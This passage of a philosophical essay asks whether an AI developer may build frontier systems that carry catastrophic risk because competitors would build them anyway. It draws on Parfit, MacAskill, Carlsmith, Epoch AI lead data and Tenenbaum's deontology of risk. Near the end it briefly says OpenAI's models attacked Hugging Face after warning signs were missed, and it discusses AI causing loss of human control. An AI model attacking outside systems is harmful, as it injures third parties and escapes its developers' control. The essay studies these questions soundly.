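The story doesn't deal with substitutes, though, because each bandit's beans add to the loss, whereas the prisoner dies whether or not Franz does his job. Derek Parfit discussed a closer case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that his own shot made no difference. If that were a defence, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit called it a mistake to look only at the effects of a single act. An act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts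 that together harm people. He identified the set by finding the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

This works less well for Sassan and Baxter. Victor would have lived only if both had behaved differently, so Parfit's test seems to put both of them in the group that killed Victor, even though Baxter never fired. This problem doesn't arise for Firm A, because in both invented cases Firm B also builds, rather than merely standing ready to. If both firms had refrained, there would have been no danger, so what each firm does belongs to a set of acts that together endanger everyone.

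Firm A will answer that it can't control Firm B. But neither gunman controlled the other, and we don't excuse either of them for that. Firm A has a better answer in the reduced-risk case, where its act makes things less bad given what Firm B is doing, whereas the second bullet didn't help the victim. Parfit's principle is only that such an act *may* be wrong, so it leaves this case open. In the equal-risk case, where Firm A's entry protects nobody, the comparison with the gunmen is hard to reject.

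Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture offers an older and simpler answer to the bandits. He urged ordinary people to take no part in lies, even if lies went on to rule the world. Glover discussed this as the Solzhenitsyn principle. Critics can object that it lets people keep their hands clean while others suffer, and in George's case that may be right. The objection is less persuasive against someone who declines to put 8 billion other people at risk.

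### Taking the dirty job on purpose

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies replaceability to career choice. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week may make a difference of only one life, if the person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine. The same reasoning applies to harm. In his example, Sophie takes a well-paid job as an engineer at a petrochemical company in order to give most of her salary away. If she turned it down, another engineer would take it and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. She might even reduce the emissions a little, since she cares about them and a typical petroleum engineer doesn't.

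Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, wherever it comes from. So if Sophie's presence doesn't raise total emissions, she makes nobody worse off, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill argues that every well-informed person among the world's worst-off would want her to take the job.

MacAskill treats a second kind of job differently. A trader who speculates on wheat may do no more harm than her replacement would have done, but she will make different trades and so hurt different people. MacAskill compares a trader who does less harm than her replacement to someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards fewer people. If she does as much harm or more, she needs a much larger benefit to justify it. He notes that it doesn't seem right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others, even when the deaths are an unintended side effect.

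Whether Firm A is more like the engineer or the trader depends on the size of the disaster. Extinction has the same victims whichever company causes it, so in this respect Firm A resembles the engineer. A smaller catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down one country's hospitals, would probably harm different people depending on whose system went wrong. Firm A would then resemble the trader, and in the equal-risk case it would have only its commercial and scientific benefits to justify the exchange.

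MacAskill asks what someone has most altruistic reason to do, not what morality permits or forbids. He also excludes careers he calls reprehensible, including those of hit men and concentration camp guards, partly because the moral reasons against them are so much stronger. Franz and Sassan both have such careers, so his argument can't show that replaceability excuses them. We can't use it to defend Firm A either until we have decided whether building a possibly catastrophic technology is also reprehensible.

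His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also reduced the harm by deliberately running his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and George would likewise have reduced it by working without enthusiasm.

A safety-motivated developer can't do this, because its customers, its influence with governments and its ability to do research on the most advanced systems all depend on building models about as good as anyone's. Firm A is closer to a George who promises to become the laboratory's most productive chemist so that the other chemists will listen to him about safety. That might still work, but it is no longer Williams's example, and Schindler's record isn't evidence for it.

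### Second thoughts at 80,000 Hours

MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that did a lot to popularise the argument but later backed away from it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the charity explained that it had introduced the idea of replaceability to separate a person's direct impact from the difference they really make. It wrote that to be confident that replaceability makes someone's impact small, you would need a much more detailed analysis, of the kind it had done for doctors. It suggested asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

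80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) considers the argument that taking a slightly harmful job at an AI company makes no difference because so many other people want it, and finds it weak. A company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, hiring you makes things worse. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people, in which case an extra recruit adds to the work that gets done instead of displacing someone. Even if the work would get done either way, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing it yourself if you believe it is harmful overall.

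The charity still doesn't tell people to avoid these companies. It thinks that some jobs there, in safety research or in protecting models from theft, may be among the most useful anywhere, and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated".

The point about talent applies more strongly to a whole company, because a new hire fills an existing vacancy, whereas the number of frontier AI developers isn't fixed. When a new developer appears, some of its investors and engineers would otherwise have worked with a competitor, and the rest would have done something else. Only the first group's choice takes money or staff away from competitors. If Firm A draws half of its money and staff from outside the industry, its arrival increases the total amount of frontier AI, and its *d* will be below 1 unless it makes its competitors safer in some other way.

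A critic on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, replying to MacAskill, raised a different worry, that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money while the blame for the harm seems to be spread thinly over a whole industry. The blog cites Allen, who claims more than three decades on Wall Street. He said that to undo the damage they had done, everyone in the mortgage securitisation business would have to give more to charity than they had ever made. Each banker could have said that someone else would have done the same job. But if each were responsible only for the harm a replacement would not have done, nobody would be responsible for the damage.

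### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually frank version of the reply in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He believed that the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or helping to cause extinction or a complete loss of human control, and that everyone who chose to work there should face this. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

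He also didn't think that better medicine and a richer economy could currently justify the danger of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even someone entirely selfish, he added, would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods. The only viable justification he could find was that someone else might build it instead, and he cautioned that this justification has bad versions too, such as wanting to be part of the action.

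Carlsmith therefore relied heavily on replaceability, but not exclusively. He also judged that Anthropic was good for the world in expectation. A company at the frontier can set an example of good practice, study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share what it learns and push for regulation. He thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

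He raised doubts about that comparison himself, because without Anthropic many of its staff might be doing safety work somewhere else. He was also wary of any case for the company that depended on its taking good actions at crippling commercial cost, and he was less sure of his conclusion than he would like. He expected to hold shares in the company and acknowledged that this could bias him.

He then argued that judging the company didn't settle how to judge his job, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work counteracts the harm. He noted that working there could still be impermissible even if the results were good. He answered that question mainly by intuition, since it seemed right to him that certain people he knew were doing safety research at AI companies.

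That intuition is easy to share, but it concerns people who work to make the systems safer, and it tells us little about whether the company may train and release those systems. A medic who joins Franz's unit to treat prisoners isn't in Franz's position, and we can approve of the medic without approving of the unit. Carlsmith seems to have noticed this gap, since he wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build these systems. He stopped short of saying that Anthropic should shut down on its own, partly because some competitors would continue whatever anyone else did. So his case depends largely on a factual claim about what those competitors would do.

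### How soon the others catch up

Some evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI and combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Half of them led for no more than about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

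But these figures count models, and a company's new model often replaces its own previous leader. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and between them the two models kept OpenAI ahead for more than six months. On the organisation's published scores, OpenAI also led from April to November 2025, with four models in succession, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That seven-month figure is more relevant to whether one company can replace another.

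But a company can lead for a long time by a small margin. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it scored 150.0, and the best model from another company, xAI's Grok 4, scored 147.1. At that rate, the gap was about two and a half months of progress.

Very little can separate the leading developers, including Anthropic. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which gave Anthropic the lead for the first time since 2024. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, or about a week. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI warns that old scores shift slightly whenever it adds new tests.

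Companies further from the frontier take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reads the short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition, with smaller and more frequent improvements. That is reasonable, but the leads are a less reliable guide to what would have happened if a leading company had never existed. Followers learn from leaders, as OpenAI did from Google's transformer, and use the leaders' success to raise money. A competitor that matches Firm A in seven weeks might have taken a year if Firm A hadn't gone first, so the short leads may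 make companies look more replaceable than they are.

There is also a bias in the other direction. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its researchers would have worked at OpenAI or Google, and those companies would have moved faster. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The scores also measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a disaster, so they can't show whether a competitor's equally capable system would have been equally dangerous.

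### What a few weeks are worth

If the short leads do show that other companies would have reached the same point within weeks or months, that supports the first premise of the risk-reduction argument, that others will build frontier AI anyway. It also suggests that Firm A's presence doesn't speed things up much, which helps support the fourth premise.

However, it creates a problem for the rest of the argument. In the invented cases, Firm A's entry removes at least half of Firm B's risk. But if Firm B releases an equally powerful model seven weeks after Firm A does, it is hard to see how Firm A's entry has removed any of that risk, since a careless company can still cause a catastrophe after a careful one has released first. If Firm B's risk stayed at 20% and Firm A added an independent 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 20% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

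The defence relies on an ambiguity. "Someone else would do it" can mean that someone else would do it *instead*, as Hans would have tortured the prisoner instead of Franz. In the AI industry it tends to mean that someone else will do it *as well*, and the evidence of short leads supports this second meaning. The danger that Firm A adds would be cancelled out only if another firm built the AI instead.

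Timing also has a cost of its own, which brings back Bennett's reply about the moment of Victor's death. Imagine the case most favourable to Firm A, in which Firm B's system would certainly have killed everyone and Firm A's system merely does it seven weeks sooner. With 8 billion people alive, those seven weeks amount to about 1.1 billion years of life, or some 13 million lifetimes of 80 years. A company that hastened everyone's death by that much could hardly say that it made no difference. (If all goes well, people also get the benefits of AI seven weeks earlier, and the same arithmetic applies to any lives that those benefits save.)

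Firm A might do better to argue that even a short lead is useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software weaknesses by itself, and that partner organisations had already been using the model to find and repair them before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. If a less careful company had reached that capability first, attackers might have had the head start. The disclosures don't show how many attacks this prevented, but a developer could gain this kind of benefit from being a few weeks ahead, and would lose it by staying out.

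The other benefit is influence, which may not require a lead. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety precautions to how capable its models became. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar policies over the following year. When Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI was ahead on Epoch AI's index.

So the reduction in Firm B's risk has to come mostly from persuasion, because reaching the frontier a few weeks before Firm B won't reduce it. This makes it somewhat harder to claim that nothing would stop Firm B. Both of Firm A's claims could still be true, since a competitor might well copy a testing policy but refuse to halt. But the more readily competitors follow Firm A's example, the less safely Firm A can assume that they would have ignored its refusal to build.

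## Constraints when the harm is only a risk

Firm A also has a defence that doesn't depend on its competitors. Its system has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it kills nobody, the firm doesn't seem to have broken a rule against killing.

A man who points a revolver at a stranger, with one bullet in ten chambers, and pulls the trigger acts wrongly even if the gun only clicks. So the defence can't be quite right, but it does expose a gap. The judge who frames an innocent man knows that the man will die, and the rescuer who pushes a boulder onto Charlie knows what it will do to him. Philosophers mostly worked out their constraints using cases like these, and applying them to someone who may or may not kill takes further argument.

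### Every risk or none

A constraint against any act that might kill someone would forbid driving a car, cooking for guests and prescribing drugs. A constraint against only those acts that are certain to kill would forbid nothing, because even a gunman who aims at the heart might miss. Versions of this dilemma go back at least to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a truck driver who could save days by cutting across farmland where local children play, though they are too short for him to see from his cab. He may not take the short cut just to sell his wheat. In July, when the children are on holiday and more of them are around, he may not take it even to bring food to a famine. But in September a strictly enforced rule keeps children out of the fields during the harvest. He still can't be certain that no child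 is there, but it seems that he may, and even must, take the short cut to deliver the food.

### A limit on the chance of killing

One way to get these verdicts is to apply the constraint only to acts whose chance of killing someone is above a set limit, such as 5%. The constraint would then forbid Firm A to build, since its risk is 10%, but would allow a more careful firm with a 4% risk to do so.

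Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. Anyone who thinks that we may shoot a murderer but never an innocent person has to say how sure we must be that the skier is a murderer, and can do so by setting a minimum probability.

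But the same probability limit can't apply to every harm. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) shows this with the example of a button that will bring you a modest benefit if you press it, but has a chance of killing one person that is just under the limit. If you then learn that it would kill a million people instead, with the same probability, you should clearly reconsider pressing it.

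So the limit has to fall as the harm grows, which is a problem for Firm A. If the limit for one death were 5%, and it fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would be one in 160 billion. No AI company could show that its system was that safe, and a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses probably couldn't either. The limit could fall more slowly, but it isn't obvious what principle would determine how slowly.

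### Probability times harm

If the limit varies with the harm, we could drop it and multiply instead. The strength of the reason against an act would then be the size of the harm times its probability, multiplied by the extra weight *w* if the agent would be doing the harm rather than allowing it. The earlier scores for Firm A were calculated this way.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a more careful version from the philosopher Seth Lazar. The agent scores each possible outcome by how strongly her moral reasons favour it. Killing one person to save five scores lower than letting the five die, so the scores include the constraint. She then averages each act's scores, weighted by probability, and chooses the act with the highest average.

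A low probability therefore reduces the weight of the harm Firm A risks only in proportion. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people counts as much as killing 800 million for certain, even before multiplying by *w*. The model's drawback is that it prohibits no act absolutely. If *w* is 10, the judge may not frame one man to save five, but he may do it to save eleven. Deontologists who accept thresholds already believe something similar when very many lives are at stake, though they may disagree about whether even the risk of extinction is enough to override a constraint.

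Tenenbaum objects to the multiplication itself, and he counts limits that vary with the seriousness of the harm as a version of it. An investor has a reason to multiply because she wants as much money as possible, and the product is her expected return. A deontologist isn't trying to maximize anything. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it is far from clear that a 10% chance of lying is a tenth as disrespectful. She also can't argue that people who multiply will commit the fewest killings in the long run, because she gave up the aim of minimizing killings when she told the judge not to frame the innocent man.

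Tenenbaum also doubts that very small differences in risk can matter as much as the model implies. Suppose you can stop an attacker only by shooting, and the bullet will very likely hit a bystander who is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further from her would lower the chance slightly. If we multiply, then in some cases that millimetre must turn a forbidden shot into a permitted one. He thinks it can't. The same objection would apply to a company that did another week of testing, lowered its risk estimate from 10.1% to 9.9%, and concluded that it could now go ahead.

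Tenenbaum rejects the defence that the weights are only rough, so that tiny differences don't count. In his example, three people are drowning in each of two bays, and your boat has a 97% chance of reaching the left bay in time and a 98% chance of reaching the right. He thinks you may toss a coin to give each group a fair chance, and that this would still be true with twenty people in each bay. But the model must also count twenty lives as worth much more than three, so a difference that was negligible with three people should become important as the numbers grow. He admits that sufficiently elaborate mathematics could match every verdict, but doubts that it would explain any of them.

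### Endangering people

Tenenbaum's own proposal is that risk changes what kind of act someone is performing. He illustrates it with three rules:

- Do not kill.
- Do not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
- You may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

He thinks an absolute ban on killing is too extreme, and uses it only to keep the example simple. The second rule might allow a high-speed car chase to catch a murderer, but not to get an apology from a driver who cut you off. The third allows you to take a child with a severe nut allergy to public places, or even to take her white-water rafting. Neither rule allows you to hold a baby out of a high window to give it fresh air.

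A difference in probability doesn't fully explain these judgements. Tenenbaum has no idea whether rafting is more dangerous than the window. He also says he is a poor driver and a terrible shot, so he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him. Many ordinary activities require driving, and the danger of rafting is inseparable from the fun, which may be why we classify them differently from the shooting and the window.

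A developer who believes that its system has a 10% chance of killing everyone is clearly endangering people, and so is one who puts the chance at 2%. A 2% risk is like playing Russian roulette with one bullet in fifty chambers, with the gun pointed at other people as well as yourself. Firm A's choice may still be justified, because preventing a catastrophe is a very significant good if anything is, but the company can't defend itself just by calling the odds low.

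Tenenbaum's approach also gives developers a duty to investigate. If you mustn't serve meat to vegetarian guests, you have to find out whether your guest is vegetarian. If she has lived in Texas all her life, she probably eats meat, but that doesn't settle the question. Once she tells you that she does, you don't need to check with her friends. A developer whose tests merely make disaster unlikely is like a host who knows only that his guest has always lived in Texas. If the host has no way of asking, Tenenbaum thinks the duty lapses, because he can't be expected to do what he can't know how to do. A developer can't use that excuse, since it can always be sure of not killing anyone with a new system by not building it.

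Tenenbaum suggests that we need more evidence to know something when the stakes are higher. He imagines that he charges children to pet his llama, Larry. One girl hates it when llamas spit, but he knows that Larry doesn't spit, so he may let her pet Larry. Then he learns that she is so allergic that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. Now he should probably refuse, although he has no new evidence about Larry. Someone who multiplies probability by harm can easily explain this, because the possible harm has grown. Tenenbaum's explanation is that he no longer knows that Larry won't spit. He admits that he can't settle whether knowledge works like this. If it does, a rule based on knowledge seems to give many of the same answers as multiplying probability by harm. On both views, the evidence a developer needs to release a photo app is nowhere near enough to release a system that might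 kill everyone.

Views that rely on vague categories face a further difficulty. If a small difference in risk can't turn a permitted act into a forbidden one, a series of small, permitted steps could lead from a trivial risk to an enormous one. Tenenbaum suggests that borderline cases may have no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on which options are available at the time. This is a problem for AI because a developer may find each new model only slightly more dangerous than the last, with no obvious point at which to stop.

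### Ten training runs

Jackson and Smith object that a limit on risk can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the rule permits you to shoot a skier only if the chance that he is innocent is at most 5%, and two skiers on different slopes each have a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shooting on its own. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.8%, so the rule forbids you to shoot both.

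An AI developer faces the same problem. Suppose it plans ten training runs, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if the earlier ones went well. Each run is within the 5% limit, but the chance that the series causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The total exceeds 5% at the third run, although that run is no more dangerous than the first. To keep the series within the limit, the developer would have to keep the risk of each run to about 0.5%.

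(If the runs share the same dangers, a safe first run is good evidence about the rest, and the risk of the later ones should fall. However, companies train new models so that they can do things the old models couldn't, which makes the old ones a less reliable guide.)

The company can't avoid the constraint by dividing the danger into smaller risks. Tenenbaum says it is wrong to shoot at Mary with a six-chamber revolver that holds four bullets. It is no better to fire once from each of six revolvers with one bullet each, or from each of 220 guns with one bullet in 200 chambers. In every version, the chance that at least one bullet fires is about two in three, even though each trigger pull in the last version has only a 0.5% chance of firing one.

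Jackson and Smith's objection doesn't affect someone who multiplies probability by harm, because the risks and benefits of the runs add up. If each run is worth its risk, all ten together are too, more or less. The objection is a problem for people who think the constraint starts to apply at a particular level of risk.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend a limit by arguing that rights belong to individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if he is innocent, but the two skiers together are not a third person with a claim of his own. They point out that a criminal justice system will almost certainly convict some innocent people over time, and most of us accept that. We wouldn't accept a system that knowingly punished Jane, who is almost certainly innocent, to reduce the number of wrongful convictions.

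Tenenbaum replies with a case in which city officials tell you that if you drive to buy running shoes, you will release a virus from your car. Everyone is immune almost all the time, but at any moment exactly one person in the world isn't, and the virus will spread from host to host until it reaches that person and kills them. Each person's chance of dying is about one in 7 billion, roughly the chance that you would kill your personal trainer by giving him a lift to the shop. Nobody has an individual complaint about so small a risk, but you obviously may not make the trip.

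The appeal to individuals is even less useful for AI. Its defenders need the risk to fall on a different person each time, and Michael Huemer has objected that it doesn't cover repeated risks to the same person. An extinction-level catastrophe threatens the same people in every run, so each of them faces an 18% chance of being killed over the whole series.

Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. For example, a man brings his dog to work, where a colleague he can't identify has a dangerous allergy to dogs. She would be in danger only if a lift broke down with both her and the dog inside, and this is so unlikely that he may bring the dog. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but an accident is now likely sooner or later. If a breakdown like that had happened on one of his occasional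 rides, he could have called it a tragic coincidence, but now he can't. He may still bring the dog in once in a while, but not every day.

Tenenbaum adds that when an act is pointless unless you mean to repeat it, a ban on the series also counts against each act. He suggests that this may be true of war, since there is little point in joining a war to shoot at the enemy now and then. It is probably true of frontier AI as well, because each model brings in the money and knowledge needed to build the next. A company that plans ten training runs should therefore have to justify the whole programme before it starts the first, rather than defend each run as an occasional ride.

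Defenders could reply that the programme is more like a justice system, which has a purpose that no single trial has. Tenenbaum treats setting up a justice system as a different act from holding a trial. But courts spread a small risk of injustice over many people and protect the same people from crime. The comparison helps the company only if its programme gives people a benefit that justifies an 18% chance of killing each of them.

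None of this covers ten companies that each do one run with a 2% risk. The total risk is the same, but no company is responsible for a series of runs. Parfit's point about the two gunmen, that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, looks more useful here than any limit on individual acts.

### A trip to the supermarket

If we count small chances of doing harm against an act, we may give them far too much weight. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should try to do as little as possible for the rest of their life.

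Their argument starts with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. Each trip has some chance of changing a conception, and a lifetime of trips very probably will. The new person will delay other people in turn, and will probably drive. An American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand kill someone, which works out at roughly one fatal accident for every hundred drivers. Over the generations, a trip that changes a conception will cause many deaths and prevent many others.

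MacAskill and Mogensen use a pair of enchanted dice to argue that these effects don't cancel out. If you roll below the average, someone's life will be saved. If you roll the average or above, someone will be killed. You get $1 for rolling. Someone who believes in constraints will say you mustn't roll, because the chance of saving a person doesn't make up for the chance of killing one.

Suppose that going out will cause 100 distant deaths and prevent 100 others, while staying at home will let 100 people die and let 100 others be saved by other causes. Suppose also that a death you cause counts twice as much as one you allow, and that a life saved counts once in either case. Staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0. Going out scores −200 + 100 = −100, and getting milk isn't enough to make up the difference. The same is true of almost anything else you might do, including saving a child's life,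 because the child will also have descendants.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that it should make us doubt the constraint, or at least the way philosophers usually combine it with modest duties to help. They prefer to avoid the conclusion by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. A deontologist might instead try to avoid it by ignoring deaths that come about through other people's choices, such as a future driver's carelessness. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a competitor will sell them if he doesn't. They think the trader is doing harm in the sense that matters. But many people would condemn the sale just as strongly if they called it enabling harm, so the example doesn't prove that the dictator's choices make no difference.

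Firm A can use this argument to reply that if a small chance of doing harm is enough to forbid building AI, it is also enough to forbid buying milk.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of harm, meaning the risk as judged beforehand. For any particular person, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Since the trip raises nobody's risk, on this view the reason against doing harm has no extra weight, and you may go.

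The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses her condition, summarising it as the claim that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk. That version would leave the shopper paralysed, while a poisoner, who raises his victim's risk, would need no more justification than someone who fails to stop him.

Unruh's actual condition also handles Tenenbaum's virus correctly. The drive to buy shoes raises everyone's risk by one in 7 billion and saves nobody, so the constraint applies in full. If nobody else were building AI, a company that carried out the ten training runs would raise everyone's risk by 18 percentage points, and it could not defend itself by comparison with the shopper. It is harder to say whether Firm A can claim to raise nobody's risk when Firm B is already building.

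Her condition also has awkward results. If everyone is equally likely to be saved or killed by the enchanted dice, rolling them raises nobody's risk, so she seems to have to give up the extra weight there as well. MacAskill and Mogensen also discuss a case, adapted from Frances Kamm, that would test a view like hers. A town can buy an ambulance with an on-board AI that makes braking impossible if someone is in the way and stopping would cost the lives of a greater number of patients on board. Every resident is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so buying the ambulance lowers everyone's risk. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it, for the same reason that it is wrong for a human driver to run someone over to save five.

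One reply is that the town is using the machine to get away with something it couldn't ask a driver to do. They answer that the purchase would be just as wrong if the law required every vehicle to be self-driving and the town had chosen this one for its efficiency. Reactions to that case may well differ. A resident who understood the odds would have good reason to vote for the ambulance, and it isn't obvious that she would be asking the town to wrong anybody.

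### Whose probability counts

The discussion so far has taken the probabilities as given, but nobody has accident statistics for a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed people disagree enormously about the risk. Suppose a company's leaders put the risk from their next model at 1%, the evidence best supports 10%, and the model will in fact never hurt anyone. If the highest permissible risk is 5%, the company may build the model if we go by its leaders' beliefs or by the facts, but not if we go by the evidence.

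Going by the facts is hard to defend. It would mean that the man with the revolver did nothing wrong if the chamber happened to be empty. It also gives no guidance, since the company can't know the facts before it builds. Afterwards, the facts determine whether the company did any harm.

In debates about AI safety, where constraints are often called *deontological bars*, there is a dispute about the other two options. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a 2026 forum post, considers the claim that there is a bar against supporting AI companies. Nobody thinks it is wrong to support a company that uses AI to help puppies. The bar depends on the belief that a company may well cause something like human extinction, and the post argues that it applies only to people who hold that belief, whether or not they think their act is wrong. Otherwise, according to the post, the bar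 is "consequentialism in disguise". On this view, critics who think a developer has the odds wrong should say so, rather than accuse it of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share their estimate.

The post has a point that ordinary rules can depend on what a person intends or believes. A guest who smashes your glass on purpose has broken a rule that a guest who drops it hasn't, and a person who repeats a falsehood he believes isn't lying. One commenter preferred the plain "thou shalt not kill", whose strength is its brevity. The reply was that people drive cars and don't think they are breaking this rule, so they must be reading something about intention into it. But a person can believe he may cause harm without intending it. The truck driver in July still isn't allowed to cross the field, even though he doesn't intend to hit a child.

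Another commenter argued that rules exist to override people's calculations, so a rule has to bind people with many different beliefs, including those convinced that it gives the wrong answer in their case. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, the essay that started the exchange, illustrates why with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Far more people believe they can foresee the good results of an assassination than actually can, so even someone who can should hold back. Developers also have money and reputations at stake in their forecasts, which is another reason they shouldn't use their own estimates to decide whether a rule applies to them.

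Relying on beliefs also means that the bar applies to a firm that worries about catastrophe and estimates the risk at 10%, but not to a firm that has never thought about the matter. Perversely, a company could then gain permission to build by avoiding safety research, like Tenenbaum's meat lover, who doesn't phone her guests in case she learns that they are vegetarians. It is also hard to say what a company believes when its staff disagree, as Anthropic's do.

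It seems better to ask what the company would believe if it had investigated properly and weighed the evidence fairly. *Deontology for Consequentialists* lists both the agent's actual state of knowledge and an ideal one among the things a deontological rule may refer to. Only the ideal state gives a careless developer a reason to investigate. This fits well with Tenenbaum's treatment of ignorance. A host who serves meat to a vegetarian because he didn't bother to ask is negligent, but he isn't to blame if he asked and her evil twin lied to him. OpenAI, which missed or failed to act on warning signs before its models attacked Hugging Face, is more like the negligent host.

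A developer can be wrong about morality as well as about the odds. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues that sincerely holding a false moral view doesn't excuse people who act on it. Her claim may well apply to a developer who has the probabilities right but wrongly believes that only the total risk matters, though not to one who has honestly misjudged the probability of a disaster. To use her argument, critics would first have to show that the developer's moral belief is false.

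## Building in order to lower a risk that everyone already faces

A developer who thinks only the total risk matters may be morally mistaken, but the mistake is understandable. In the reduced-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Firm A stays out and 17% if it builds. The constraint is supposed to protect people from being killed, yet people are more likely to be killed if Firm A obeys it.

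### The paradox of deontology

Philosophers call the general version of this problem the paradox of deontology. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, why is it wrong for Foot's judge to frame and execute one man to stop the rioters from killing five?

Robert Nozick raised the puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. One response is that everyone should minimise violations of rights, whoever commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* classes it as a form of consequentialism, because it counts respect for rights as one of the good things to maximise. Nozick thought instead that rights are side-constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations. A Pomona College page on Nozick adds that a sheriff in the judge's position therefore isn't torn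 between two duties, since he can keep the rule by leaving the man alone.

Nozick's reason for accepting constraints was that people are separate from one another. You can sensibly put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers also benefits. The same reasoning doesn't allow a society to make one member suffer for the sake of the rest, because a society isn't a larger person who receives the benefit. The man whom the judge frames has only his own life, and the people saved by framing him can't compensate him for losing it. Essential Scholars (2022) traces Nozick's side-constraints to what he called the "fact of our separate existences".

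Frances Kamm developed a hint of Nozick's into another answer. On her view, people are inviolable to the extent that others may not harm them for someone else's benefit. This status depends on what others are permitted to do to them, not on what actually happens. If the judge refuses to frame the man and the rioters kill five people, those five were still as inviolable as anyone, because the rioters had no right to kill them. If the judge were allowed to frame the man, everyone would have a lower status, including the five he saved. So the constraint gives each person a higher status, even though more people die when the judge obeys it.

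Critics reply that being someone whom others must save is also a kind of status, and that a rule in favour of framing the man would raise it. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling challenge the strategy of basing constraints on something valuable. They prefer a traditional defence like W. D. Ross's, on which what is right is independent of what is good. This avoids the dispute over status but leaves the puzzle unsolved for anyone who wanted an explanation.

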